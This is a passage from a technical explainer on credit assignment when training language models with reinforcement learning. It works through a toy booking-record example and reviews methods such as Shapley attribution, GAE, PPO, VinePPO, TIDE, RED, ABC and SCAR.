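Suppose the customer also asked for a ground-floor room and the check now requires the record to include that request. The policy gets the city and the date right, writes the comment, and then either adds the request or ends the record, each with probability 1/2. If it ends the record, the value drops from 1/2 to 0, so the end token has an advantage of −1/2. A reader looking for faulty words won't find any, because the error is an omission.

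A flip test can detect this omission only if it includes additions, and a Shapley calculation can include it only if the decision to end the record counts as a part. Even the advantage does not detect the omission if the policy never mentions special requests, because the value is then already 0 before the record ends and no action lowers it.

Judging that something is missing from an output requires a standard from outside it. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a method for diagnosing failed agents, builds such a standard from the task, the agents' roles, their tools and the failed final answer. The standard lists risks such as a skipped verification. *FALAT* leaves out the intermediate steps when building it, because after an early error the later steps may be reasonable responses to a false premise, and a check for internal consistency would miss the original error.

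Parts can also be good on their own and still clash. In the variant where the greeting and the sign-off must be in the same language, the greeting leaves the value at 1/2, whichever language the policy picks. If the policy then signs off in the other language, the value falls to 0. The advantages are 0 for the greeting and −1/2 for the sign-off only because the sign-off comes second.

The flip test gives −1 to each phrase, since changing either one would fix the record, and so counts a single failure twice. The Shapley value of each phrase is −1/4. Someone marking faults has no good option, because neither phrase breaks a rule on its own, and marking only one would suggest that the other has to stay.

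Repetition causes the opposite problem. Suppose the record has two places to mention a late arrival, the policy uses each with probability 1/2, and the check requires at least one mention. The empty record then has a value of 3/4. If the policy uses both places, the first mention has an advantage of 1/4 and the second has none. The flip test gives zero to both, because removing either one leaves the other. Removing both mentions would make the booking fail, yet the test scores them the same as two unnecessary comments. The Shapley value gives 1/8 to each mention.

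These small Shapley values reflect a real contribution that two parts share. Feng and colleagues write that a low or negative value may mean an utterance is redundant or even harmful. Deleting every part with a low value could therefore remove both copies of a necessary point.

An early choice can also make a later error more likely. Suppose the city is right and the policy first chooses whether to write the date in words or in numerals, each with probability 1/2. The check accepts both formats. The policy gets the date right 90 percent of the time in words, but it confuses day and month half the time in numerals, so the value before the choice is 0.7. If the policy chooses numerals and then gets the date wrong, the advantages are −0.2 for the format and −0.5 for the date.

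If the flip test changes only the format and keeps the wrong date, the format scores 0. If the policy instead writes the date again after the change, the expected reward is 0.9, and the format scores −0.9. The Shapley values are −0.1 for the format and −0.6 for the date. The format's value is only half its advantage because in one of the two orders the wrong date is already in place, so the format makes no difference. A person marking faults would mark only the date, since numerals are allowed.

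*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the question of where a run first deviated in a way that led to the failure from the question of which correction would have avoided it. According to the paper, the two answers may not match exactly.

An error can also pass unchanged into later steps. *DeFA* (2026) describes an agent system that retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, compares two rankings at step 16 and outputs the resulting count at step 19. The wrong answer appears at step 19, but *DeFA* attributes the failure to step 16, which matches the human annotation. Similarly, a writer can reason correctly from a wrong figure several paragraphs earlier and reach a false conclusion, which is a fault if each part is judged only by whether it is true.

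### Why the total reward does not fix the shares

The reward for one output gives only one equation for the credit shares of its parts. If the total credit is the reward minus 1/4, the shares of the city, the date and the comment in the correct record must add up to 3/4, and infinitely many sets of three numbers do that. A check of the city alone would also have given this record a reward of 1, but the date would then deserve no credit. Telling the two checks apart requires knowing what other records would have scored.

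Even when the rewards of all eight possible records are known, each part's share of the credit can depend on the order in which the policy writes the parts. If the policy wrote the date before the city, the advantages in the correct record would be 1/2 for the city and 1/4 for the date, the reverse of the values in the table. The Shapley value removes this dependence by averaging over both orders, so it gives 3/8 to each.

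The shares also depend on the policy. If the policy already wrote Lisbon with probability 0.9, the city's advantage in the correct record would be only 0.05 and its Shapley value 0.075, because the policy would nearly always have written Lisbon anyway. The flip score would still be 1, because a wrong city would still ruin the booking.

Li, Lee and Bareinboim show this effect in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026), using a small grid world where an agent has to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They calculate Shapley values twice for the same successful 13-step run, each time replacing its actions with those of a different baseline policy. When the baseline acts at random, all the steps get similar credit, with less after the door. When the baseline walks towards its target but ignores walls, the steps after the door get almost nothing, and the credit goes to picking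 up the key, opening the door and moving through the first room.

The Shapley formula guarantees unique shares only after someone has chosen the function $v$. Cao and colleagues say the policy would ideally resample the absent parts, but their implementation replaces them with empty spaces. Suppose a booking with a blank city or date always fails. In the correct record, the city and the date then get 1/2 each instead of 3/8. In every failed record, all the fields get zero, because no set of them could earn the reward.

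Blanks are even riskier with a reward model, because it was trained on complete texts. In *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, Zhang (2025) criticises earlier methods for scoring partial texts outside the reward model's training data, and presents *SCAR* as a solution. But a text full of gaps may be just as unfamiliar to the model.

*SCAR* also sets the value of the empty text to 0, although a reward model's scores have no natural zero. With three parts, adding 9 points to every score would therefore add 3 points to each part's share, even if the part is a comment that has no effect. Subtracting a baseline from the total, as in the table, avoids this.

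Finally, the credit a part gets depends on how the text is divided into parts. If the day and the month were separate fields, the blank version would give 1/3 each to the city, the day and the month, so the city's share would fall from 1/2 even though the text and the reward stayed the same. Cao and colleagues treat the choice between words, phrases and sentences as an adjustable setting, partly because the number of possible combinations doubles with every extra part.

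### Credit for a policy update, an explanation or a repair

The advantage is the natural measure of credit for a policy update because it appears in the policy gradient. It reflects how good a choice is under the current policy, including the effect of mistakes that policy is likely to make later. It therefore penalises the numerals in the date example, even though numerals are acceptable in themselves.

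Shapley values can give the same update on average when the choices are independent. In the booking record, the update to the date's logit is the date's credit times plus or minus one half. This is 3/16 in both Lisbon records and 1/16 in both Porto records, which averages to the exact gradient of 1/8. In the date-format example, where the second choice depends on the first, the format always gets half its advantage, so the policy would learn to avoid numerals half as fast.

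Li and colleagues handle such dependence by letting the policy choose again at every later step where the state has changed. They state as a lemma that their credits preserve the expected gradient, but the booking record seems to be a counterexample if the state is the text so far. Under their rule, the date would get credits of 3/8 and −3/8 after Lisbon and zero after Porto. The average push would then be 3/32 instead of the correct 1/8. They also say that their method speeds up learning only a little when the environment is deterministic. Text generation is deterministic in this sense.

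Even exact advantages leave some information unused. In the record with Porto and 5 March, the policy learns nothing about dates because the date gets no update. A person who marked both faults would supply information that the final reward does not contain. But training on those marks could teach the policy to meet the person's standard, which may differ from what the reward measures. For example, marking "Many thanks" as too formal would change the comments without making more bookings succeed.

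The best notion of credit for an explanation depends on what the reader wants to know. The flip test can find what would have changed the result, but if there are two errors, one has to try changing several parts together. The Shapley value measures how much each part added to or took from the score. It handles clashes and repetition more evenly than the flip test, but the explanation should also state what replaced the absent parts. If the reader wants to know why a particular person gave a low rating, the answer is that person's reason, provided people can report their reasons accurately.

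A repair has to turn a failed output into a successful one. Rafi and colleagues define its target as the smallest set of steps whose correction would recover the expected result. When an editor corrects the finished record with Porto and 5 March, that set contains both the city and the date, even though each has a flip score of zero. When the greeting and sign-off are in different languages, two repairs are equally small. An editor can't use credit to choose between them, but might choose the language the customer used.

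## Estimating credit by predicting how the output will turn out

A token's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it, so an algorithm can estimate it by predicting the final score from the unfinished output at each point. It can train a second network to make these predictions, or have the policy finish the same partial output many times and average the scores. Small prediction errors matter with either method, because each advantage is the difference between two predictions and is often small itself.

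### Temporal-difference learning

The simplest way to learn values is to wait for the final score and move the prediction for every earlier state towards it. Temporal-difference learning moves each prediction towards the next prediction instead. After the step from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ it computes the error

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

and adds $\alpha\,\delta_t$ to $V(s_t)$, where $\alpha$ is a learning rate. With a sequence-final reward and no discounting, $\delta_t$ is just the change in the predicted score, except at the last action, where the actual score takes the place of the next prediction. If the predictions were exact, $\delta_t$ would equal the advantage.

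Suppose a table holds one value for each partial booking record, all starting at 0, and $\alpha$ is 1/2. In three attempts in a row, the policy writes Lisbon, then 3 May, then "Thank you", and succeeds each time. The first success changes only the prediction for the record with both city and date filled in, which rises to 1/2. The second also raises the prediction for the record with only the city, to 1/4. The prediction for the empty record doesn't change until the third success, which raises it to 1/8.

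Learning starts slowly, but the targets are later less noisy than the final score. Once the later predictions are right, the prediction for the empty record moves towards 1/2 after Lisbon and towards 0 after Porto. These targets have a variance of 1/16, while the final score has a variance of 3/16 because it also depends on whether the policy happens to get the date right.

Long texts almost never repeat, so a table is useless and a neural network has to generalise from one partial text to another. This value network usually starts as a copy of the language model, with the output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) puts its memory needs at 112 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters, including the data the training software keeps for each parameter.

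### Generalized advantage estimation

PPO turns the network's predictions into advantages by a formula that Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, tested on simulated robots learning to walk. It adds up the present prediction error and all later ones, with shrinking weights:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

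The parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0$, the estimate includes only the change in prediction at the token itself. At $\lambda = 1$, without discounting, the later predictions cancel and leave $\hat{A}_t = R - V(s_t)$, the final score minus the prediction just before the token.

For the record with Lisbon and 5 March, exact values would give these estimates:

| $\lambda$ | City | Date | Comment |
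|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | −1/2 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | −1/4 | −1/2 | 0 |

At $\lambda = 1$, the wrong date lowers the advantage estimated for Lisbon. The estimate would have been 3/4 if the policy had gone on to write 3 May. It averages out to the true advantage of 1/4, but varies a lot from one rollout to the next. At $\lambda = 0$, the estimate is 1/4 every time.

If the network is poor, however, $\lambda = 1$ works better than $\lambda = 0$. Suppose the network has learned only the average score and predicts 1/4 for every unfinished record. At $\lambda = 0$, the city and the date get no credit, while the comment gets $R - 1/4$ only because it comes last. The policy would never learn to prefer Lisbon, even with more rollouts. At $\lambda = 1$, every field gets $R - 1/4$, which is the shared signal of GRPO without its scaling. This signal is noisy but right on average.

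A low $\lambda$ reduces variance but adds bias wherever the network is wrong. Schulman and colleagues consider bias the worse problem, because an algorithm with biased estimates can settle on a poor policy even with unlimited data. In a long text, even $\lambda = 0.95$ gives the final score a weight of only 0.6 percent in the estimate for a token 100 positions earlier, and the network's predictions supply the rest. Kazemnejad and colleagues tried values from 0.95 to 1 for PPO on mathematics problems and found that 1 worked best.

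PPO itself, as Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, defined it, goes over each batch of rollouts several times. It maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big),$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's new probability divided by its old one and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. Once a token's probability has moved 20 percent in the direction that its advantage favours, moving it further brings no gain. The clipping keeps updates small, but all the information about which tokens mattered has to come from $\hat{A}_t$, and so from the value network.

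### Letting the policy finish the output

A language model can resume from any point in a text: one feeds the partial text back in and samples the rest. Doing this $K$ times and averaging the scores estimates the value directly, with no second network:

$$\hat{V}(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\text{completion } k).$$

If the score is 0 or 1, the standard error of this estimate is $\sqrt{V(1-V)/K}$. For a value of 1/2, such as the record after Lisbon, that is $0.5/\sqrt{K}$, so 25 completions give an error of 0.1 and an error of 0.01 would take 2,500. An advantage needs two such estimates, and their errors combine. For the correct record, with Lisbon and 3 May:

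| Field | True advantage | Error, K = 9 | Error, K = 25 | Error, K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Date | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Comment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With nine completions, the error for the city is nearly as large as the advantage. The comment's estimate is exact for any $K$, because every completion of a record with the right city and date succeeds. Sampling errors average out to zero, unlike a value network's errors, so even one completion per state gives the correct gradient on average.

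### VinePPO

Kazemnejad and colleagues built their algorithm VinePPO on this idea after testing how accurate value networks are. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B with PPO on competition problems from MATH, and estimated the true value at each reasoning step from 256 completions. Early in training, few of the network's predictions fell within 0.05 of that estimate, and the share rose only to 65 percent. They also tested whether the network could identify the best of five possible next steps from the same starting point, and for most of the training it did little better than chance.

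The network explained 70 to 90 percent of the variance in values, so it was well trained by the usual measure. Both findings can hold if the network mostly distinguishes easy problems from hard ones. That would account for much of the variance but wouldn't help to choose between two steps in the same solution, which credit assignment requires. The predictions also got worse towards the end of a solution. The authors suspect that the network had memorised familiar openings and could not generalise to the more varied later steps.

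VinePPO estimates the value at the start of each reasoning step from nine completions generated from that point, instead of using a value network, and leaves the rest of PPO unchanged. A step is usually a line or a clause, and the change in value across it becomes the advantage of every token in it. The policy does not train on the extra completions.

With nine completions, VinePPO's estimates fell within 0.05 of the reference value 70 to 90 percent of the time. Much of this accuracy must come from steps where success or failure was already nearly certain. An estimate from nine completions is always a multiple of 1/9, so if the true value is exactly 0.5, the nearest possible estimates, 0.44 and 0.56, both miss. For values in the middle of the range, an estimate lands within 0.05 about a quarter of the time at best. It also helps that most steps in the MATH solutions changed the chance of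 success little or not at all.

One of the paper's worked examples gives a function $f$ and a rule for $g(f(x))$ and asks for $g(4)$. In its second step, the model tries to find $f(4)$ instead of the $x$ for which $f(x) = 4$. That step has an advantage of −0.6, and all the later ones have 0. In another example, two routine, correct steps in adding fractions have advantages of −0.3 and 0.4. Kazemnejad and colleagues note that neither step is a real mistake or insight. Sampling error could explain these advantages because both depend on the value estimated between the two steps. If that estimate was too low, the first step would look harmful and the second helpful.

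The training experiments used DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of easier grade-school problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. Every method trained on 64 rollouts per question. VinePPO had the highest test accuracy for both models on both datasets, ahead of PPO, GRPO and three other methods that give all tokens in an output the same weight. Its lead was larger on MATH, where PPO reached 42.8 percent with the 7B model. When the methods were compared at equal training accuracy, VinePPO also had higher test accuracy than the others.

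The extra sampling makes each training step slower, but VinePPO needed fewer steps to match PPO's best accuracy on MATH:

| Model | PPO, seconds per step | VinePPO, seconds per step | Reduction in steps | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 | 380 | 9 times | 3.0 times |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 | 583 | 2.8 times | 1.51 times |

The figures for the 7B model are consistent with each other. The smaller model's speed-up is less certain, because taking one-ninth as many steps, each 4.75 times as long, would make training about 1.9 times faster, not 3.0 times. Raising the number of completions from 1 to 3 and then to 9 improved the small model's accuracy and shortened the total time.

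Since PPO and VinePPO differ only in how they estimate values, comparing them gives good evidence that better credit assignment helps. The evidence against uniform credit is weaker, because GRPO had the same number of training rollouts but none of the additional completions. With a larger group, GRPO might have closed some of the gap for the same amount of computation.

### Choosing where to resample

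VinePPO's answers had at most 1,024 tokens. Suppose each step has 50 tokens and the policy generates nine completions from each step. An answer of 1,000 tokens then has 20 steps, with about 500 tokens left to write on average, which comes to 90,000 extra tokens. An answer of 20,000 tokens would need 36 million. The number of extra tokens grows with the square of the answer's length, because a longer answer has more points to resample from and more text to write after each.

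One remedy is to resample at only a few points. *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore*, from 2025, starts new completions at positions where the policy is uncertain. Completions can also share their beginnings in a tree. On the booking record, the policy could sample two cities, two dates for each city and two comments for each date. That yields eight finished records from 14 sampled fields instead of 24. Averaging the rewards of the records below each branching point gives a value for that partial record.

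The tree saves less work than it appears to, because the rewards of records that share a city are correlated. Its estimate for the empty record has a standard error of 0.25, the same as three independent records would give with only nine generated fields. The tree's five extra fields improve the estimates for the later states.

### How a token's probability limits its credit

There is a reason to look for uncertain positions. Let the policy choose action $a$ with probability $p$, and let $\bar{Q}$ be the average action value of the alternatives, weighted by how often the policy would choose them. The value of the state is then $V = pQ + (1-p)\bar{Q}$, so

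$$A = Q - V = (1-p)\,(Q - \bar{Q}), \qquad |A| \le (1-p)\,(R_{\max} - R_{\min}).$$

If scores lie between 0 and 1, a token with probability 0.99 has an advantage between −0.01 and 0.01. Resampling around such a token is wasteful, because an estimate from 25 completions can be off by 0.1. In the booking record, every option has probability 1/2, so an advantage can be at most 1/2 in size. In the correct record, the date has an advantage of 1/2 and the city has an advantage of 1/4.

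The limit applies to the token that the policy chose. If the policy instead draws an unlikely alternative at the same position, that token can have an advantage close to 1 or −1.

A token can be wrong even when the policy is nearly certain to write it. Suppose the policy writes Porto 99 percent of the time. The empty record has a value of 0.005, and Porto's advantage is −0.005, so the policy would learn about the mistake mainly from the one record in a hundred that has Lisbon. Someone who marks faults would still mark Porto every time.

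The policy's uncertainty can rule tokens out, but it can't identify the ones that mattered, because an uncertain token may deserve no credit. The policy is as unsure about the comment as about the city and the date, yet the comment's advantage is always zero.

### Weighting tokens by uncertainty

Several recent methods nevertheless use uncertainty to divide credit, because measuring it takes almost no computation. The usual measure is entropy, $-\sum_a p(a) \log p(a)$, which is zero when one token is certain and largest when all tokens are equally likely. On the untrained booking record, entropy is the same for all three fields, so weighting credit by entropy would leave it uniform.

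Zhang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, combine entropy with a measure of how far the policy has moved from its reference model, the fixed model from before reinforcement learning. For each position they compute

$$d_t = 1 - \sum_a \sqrt{\pi(a \mid s_t)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s_t)},$$

which is 0 if the two models agree and 1 if they have no likely token in common. They multiply $d_t$ by $h_t^{\kappa}$, where $h_t$ is the entropy divided by its maximum and $\kappa$ is an adjustable strength. The resulting scores become weights

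$$w_t = T\,\frac{\exp(d_t h_t^{\kappa}/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(d_j h_j^{\kappa}/\tau)},$$

with $T$ the number of tokens and $\tau$ set to 0.5. The weights average 1, and each token's advantage is its weight times the advantage that GRPO gives the whole output.

TIDE is based on the idea that an answer often succeeds because of the tokens where the policy departed from the reference model. The entropy factor is meant to exclude departures made with high confidence, which the paper describes as likely hallucinations. In a failed answer, TIDE replaces $d_t$ with $1 - d_t$, so the blame goes to uncertain tokens where the policy stayed close to the reference model.

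On the booking record, this method assigns credit for success better than blame for failure. At the start, the policy equals the reference model and all weights are 1. Suppose the policy has since learned to write Lisbon with probability 0.9, while the comment's probability is still 1/2, and take $\kappa = 1$. In a successful record, the city gets about 10 percent more weight than the comment. In a failed record with Porto, the comment gets 3.2 times the weight of the city, although the city caused the failure.

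These contrasts are much weaker with a real vocabulary. With 150,000 tokens, an even choice between two of them has only about 6 percent of the maximum entropy. At $\kappa = 1$, a token chosen this way could get at most 12 percent more weight than a completely certain one, even though the limit above implies that the certain token should get no credit. A smaller $\kappa$ would widen the gap.

Positive weights also cannot change the direction of an update. In the record with Lisbon and 5 March, Lisbon still becomes less likely, whatever its weight. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation. It weights tokens by how much the policy's predictions change when the prompt asks for a wrong answer.

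TIDE's results are nonetheless good. Zhang, Min and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with different weights and measured its average accuracy on two years of AIME problems:

| Source of the weights | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 36% | 18% |
| Random, with the same variance | 36% | 18% |
| Entropy only | 39% | 20% |
| Deviation from the reference only | 40% | 21% |
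| Extra weight on high-entropy tokens | 41% | 22% |
| Deviation times entropy (TIDE) | 43% | 24% |

Random weights brought no gain, so uneven weighting alone does not explain the improvement. Simply favoring high-entropy tokens recovered most of it, which suggests that uncertainty is a useful rough guide in mathematics, where fewer of the uncertain tokens may be like the comment. The differences between the better rows are small. Another table in the paper gives 38 and 20 percent for what appears to be the same use of deviation alone, and the authors used AIME 2024 to choose their settings. With a 32-billion-parameter model, TIDE scored 1.0 to 1.7 points higher than the strongest competing method on six other problem sets.

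The paper also checks whether the weights are higher on tokens that matter. A judge model labelled the pivotal reasoning steps, and a separate test counted a token as pivotal if masking or resampling it changed the outcome. TIDE's score ranked a pivotal token above an ordinary one about 80 percent of the time, against 68 percent for deviation alone. Disturbing the 5 percent of tokens with the highest scores lowered accuracy by 17.6 points, compared with 3.2 for a random 5 percent. The ranking test has no result for entropy alone, so it doesn't show how much deviation adds to entropy.

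Training with this method takes 3.6 percent longer than with GRPO, whereas PPO with its value network took 129 percent longer in the same set-up. But unlike resampling, the method doesn't test what would have happened after a different token.

### Estimates depend on the policy and the scorer

An advantage depends on the policy, so every estimate of it becomes outdated as the policy learns. If the policy learns to get the date right nine times out of ten but still gets the city right only half the time, Lisbon's advantage rises from 0.25 to 0.45. New completions reflect the change immediately, but a value network trained on older rollouts needs further training on new ones.

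Resampling also assumes that one can return to the same situation. This is nearly true for written text, though Zhang's survey cites evidence that feeding a text back in does not restore the model's exact internal state and adds some noise. But an agent's situation also includes things outside the text, such as web pages and files. Zhang gives an example in which a hidden condition determines whether an agent takes action A or action B, and the agent always succeeds. A might work under either condition while B works only under the condition in which the agent chose it, or the reverse might be true. The log would be identical in both cases, so the log alone cannot be used to determine which action deserves more credit.

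The number of scores required is the most serious obstacle to using human judges. VinePPO trains on 512 answers at a time. If each answer has ten steps, nine completions per step require about 46,000 scores for a single update. A program can check that many final answers, but a person who took one minute for each would need 768 hours. A reward model could score the completions instead, but the estimates would then measure each step's effect on the reward model's score, including any errors in it. A value network needs only one score per finished output, but it still has to learn from those scores which steps made the difference, and PPO's network did little better than chance at this.

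## Dividing the final score among the parts

Reward redistribution divides the final score among the actions, so the policy receives a small reward at every step. Most recent methods need no extra completions because they compute the shares from a reward model that training already uses. But a careless division can change what the policy learns to do.

### When a division leaves the goal unchanged

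Let $\tilde r_t(x,y)$ be the share of the action at step $t$ in the output $y$. A division is safe if the shares of every complete output add up to its original reward, because every policy then keeps its expected reward:

$$\begin{aligned}\tilde J(\pi) &= \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \sum_t \tilde r_t(x,y) \\ &= \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, R(x,y) = J(\pi).\end{aligned}$$

The best policy under the shares is therefore also the best under the original reward. The proof assumes no discounting. It still holds if the shares add up to $R(x,y) - c(x)$, where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt, because subtracting $c(x)$ changes every policy's expected reward by the same amount.

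Suppose a designer ignores the condition and gives 0.6 for the right city and 0.4 for the right date. The correct booking record still scores 1, but a record with Lisbon and 5 March now scores 0.6 instead of 0. A policy that always writes this record would average 0.6 without ever making a successful booking, while one that gets both fields right half the time, and both wrong otherwise, would average only 0.5.

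Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved a closely related result in 1999. Their method, potential-based shaping, attaches a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every state and adds

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. The added terms do not change which policies are optimal. Without discounting, they cancel along the output until only the last potential minus the first remains. If finished outputs have a potential of zero, the total changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the prompt.

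If the potential of each partial booking record is its exact value, each part's share equals its advantage. In the correct record, these shares are 1/4, 1/2 and 0.

RUDDER, a 2019 method by Jose Arjona-Medina and colleagues, derives the same shares differently. It calls two decision problems return-equivalent if they differ only in how they distribute the reward and have the same expected total. Such problems have the same optimal policies. RUDDER looks for a division in which the expected future reward is always zero, so that each action is credited immediately with its whole effect on the outcome. The advantages in the booking record meet this condition. After Lisbon, the date earns 1/2 or −1/2 with equal probability, so its expected reward is zero. RUDDER must learn to predict the final score to find these shares, so a perfect division is as hard to obtain as exact values.

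A division that keeps the goal can still make the learning algorithm fail. PPO credits an action only with the rewards that arrive from that action onwards. If a rule gives the whole score to the city, the correct record has shares of 1, 0 and 0. The shares still add up to the final score, but no reward arrives at the date or after it, so PPO would never learn to write 3 May. This happens because the city's share depends on a date that the policy has not yet written. Potential-based shares avoid the problem because each depends only on the text up to and including its own action.

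### Differences between prefix scores

A reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a score. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RED*, apply that layer at every token, which gives a score for each prefix of the output in a single pass. A token's share is the change in this score:

$$\tilde r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{<t}).$$

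The intermediate scores cancel, so the shares add up to the final score minus the score of the prompt alone, which satisfies the condition. In the paper's example, a user asks whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse. The answer scores 0.8, and its first word, "Yes", gets the largest share.

These shares amount to potential-based shaping with the prefix score as the potential. If PPO's value network were exact, they would not change the advantages, because the network's predictions would shift by the same amounts. While the network is still inaccurate, RED can help by supplying the prefix scores as initial value estimates.

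Li, Li and colleagues trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer questions from the Nectar dataset. They measured the average score from the reward model and also had GPT-4 compare the answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning:

| Base model | Reward, PPO | Reward, RED | GPT-4 wins and losses, PPO | GPT-4 wins and losses, RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 1.46 | 3.48 | 33.5%, 31.5% | 59.5%, 20.5% |
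| LLaMA3 | 3.97 | 5.63 | 38.0%, 25.5% | 44.5%, 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 4.16 | 4.50 | 28.5%, 22.0% | 33.5%, 28.5% |

The reward rose for all three models, but GPT-4's comparisons showed a clear improvement only for the oldest, LLaMA. For the other two, wins and losses both rose by about six points, so RED mainly reduced the number of ties.

The division can be useful even when it is inaccurate. In another experiment, the researchers added random noise to every token's share, with a standard deviation as large as that of the shares, and corrected the last share to keep the total the same. Training with these noisy shares still beat PPO with a single final reward. Noise that does not depend on the chosen tokens averages out over many rollouts, but a consistent error in the reward model would not.

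### Scoring unfinished text

A reward model learns only from complete outputs, so its training sets no target for the score of a partial one. That score could mean the reward to expect once the policy finishes the text, or the score the text would deserve if it stopped there. Credit assignment needs the first, but the model may give something closer to the second and penalise a good beginning for being incomplete.

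Suppose a reward model scores the booking prompt at 0.25, the record with only Lisbon at 0.9, the record with Lisbon and 3 May at 0.2, and the finished record at 1. The shares are 0.65, −0.7 and 0.8. They correctly add up to 0.75, the difference between the first and last scores, but they penalise the correct date and reward the irrelevant comment.

The harm this does depends on PPO's parameter $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$, the remaining shares at any token add up to the final score minus the prefix score. The prefix score then acts as a baseline, and a bad baseline adds noise without bias. At lower values of $\lambda$, the value network has to learn to cancel the errors, and the updates are biased until it does.

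Some scorers cannot score partial text. For example, a program that compares final answers cannot score half a proof, which has no final answer yet. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their method, SCAR.

One way around the problem is to replace a sentence instead of removing it, so that the reward model always scores a complete answer. In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) score versions of an answer with one sentence replaced, use those scores to estimate each sentence's influence, and divide the final score first among sentences and then among tokens. They argue that people judge text by claims and sentences, so going straight to tokens can amplify the noise in a reward model. The shares add up to the final score but all have the same sign, so a bad sentence in a good answer still gets a positive reward.

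### Attention weights

In each layer of a transformer, the model updates its representation of a token with a weighted average of information from other tokens. The weights are called attention, and they add up to 1. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use them to divide the final score. Their method, Attention Based Credit (ABC), takes the weights from the reward model's last layer at the position where it computes the score, and rescales them over the generated tokens. A token with weight $\alpha_t$ then receives

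$$\tilde r_t = \beta\,\alpha_t\, R(x,y) + (1-\beta)\, R(x,y)\,[t = T],$$

where the bracket is 1 at the last token and 0 elsewhere, and $\beta$ sets how much of the score to spread out. The shares add up to $R(x,y)$ for any $\beta$. The paper also gives a version that adds the attention shares on top of the full final reward. This doubles the total, which leaves the best policy for the reward alone unchanged but halves the relative weight of any penalty for drifting from the reference model.

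Chan and colleagues' proof that ABC is safe treats it as potential-based shaping, where the potential is the final score times the attention so far. A partial text determines this potential only if its continuation is fixed, but during training the policy samples the continuation at random. The condition that the parts' rewards sum to the final score is a stronger argument that ABC preserves the training goal, but it does not solve the problem with PPO. If the city has 60 percent of the attention, only 40 percent of the score arrives at the date or later, so the date's update is too small.

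The experiments compared ABC with a single final reward and with a uniform division, which gives every token the same share. The average rewards during training were:

| Task | Final reward only | Uniform | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Answers from an assistant | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

On film reviews, ABC reached ordinary training's best reward in fewer than half as many steps. For the assistant, an automatic judge preferred ABC's answers to those from ordinary training 69 percent of the time. When the researchers forced the reviews to be up to 160 tokens long, training with a single final reward often collapsed, while ABC and the uniform division stayed stable. The uniform division also brought most of the gain for the assistant, although it contains no information about which tokens mattered. Some of ABC's benefit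 therefore comes from spreading the reward out, regardless of which tokens receive it.

In the Nectar experiment by Li, Li and colleagues, however, ABC did worse than ordinary PPO. With LLaMA, the reward was −0.43 for ABC and 1.46 for PPO. The researchers suspect that attention did not capture which tokens had contributed to the score.

Attention alone can't show what caused a score. A weight measures how much one layer draws on a position, but not whether the information there raised or lowered the score. By the last layer, each position also carries information that earlier layers moved there from other tokens, so a full stop can have a large weight because its representation summarises the whole sentence. Cao and colleagues show a film review in which ABC gives much of the credit to the final full stop and almost none to the words that express an opinion. When attention is concentrated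 at the end like this, the reward arrives nearly as late as it did before.

Attention weights are never negative, so every share also has the same sign as the final score. When the score is positive, a wrong date earns a reward along with the correct city. The sign is partly arbitrary because a reward model's scores have no natural zero, but RED's shares do not depend on where the zero lies.

### Shapley values over spans

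SCAR gives each span a reward equal to its approximate Shapley value, which is the span's average contribution to the score over all the orders in which the spans could be added. It assigns this reward to the span's last token. The rewards add up to the final score when the value of the empty text is set to zero. A span's reward can be negative, as with a phrase such as "disturbing to sit through" in a favourable review.

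For 20 spans, the exact calculation would need more than a million scores. Cao and colleagues reduce this number by grouping words into a tree based on the sentence's grammar. To calculate a span's share, they try different combinations within its group but treat every other group as a block, either all present or all absent. These shares are called Owen values, and the number of scores they require grows only with the square of the number of spans.

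Like ABC, this method can assign credit before the policy has written the last part needed for success. If a booking fails whenever the city or date is blank, the city and date in a correct record each get 1/2 of the score, and the third part gets 0. Under PPO, the city's update has the right average size, but the date's is half as large as it should be because half the score was already given at the city.

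After training, SCAR had a higher average reward on test prompts than a single final reward or a uniform division:

| Task | Final reward only | Uniform | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
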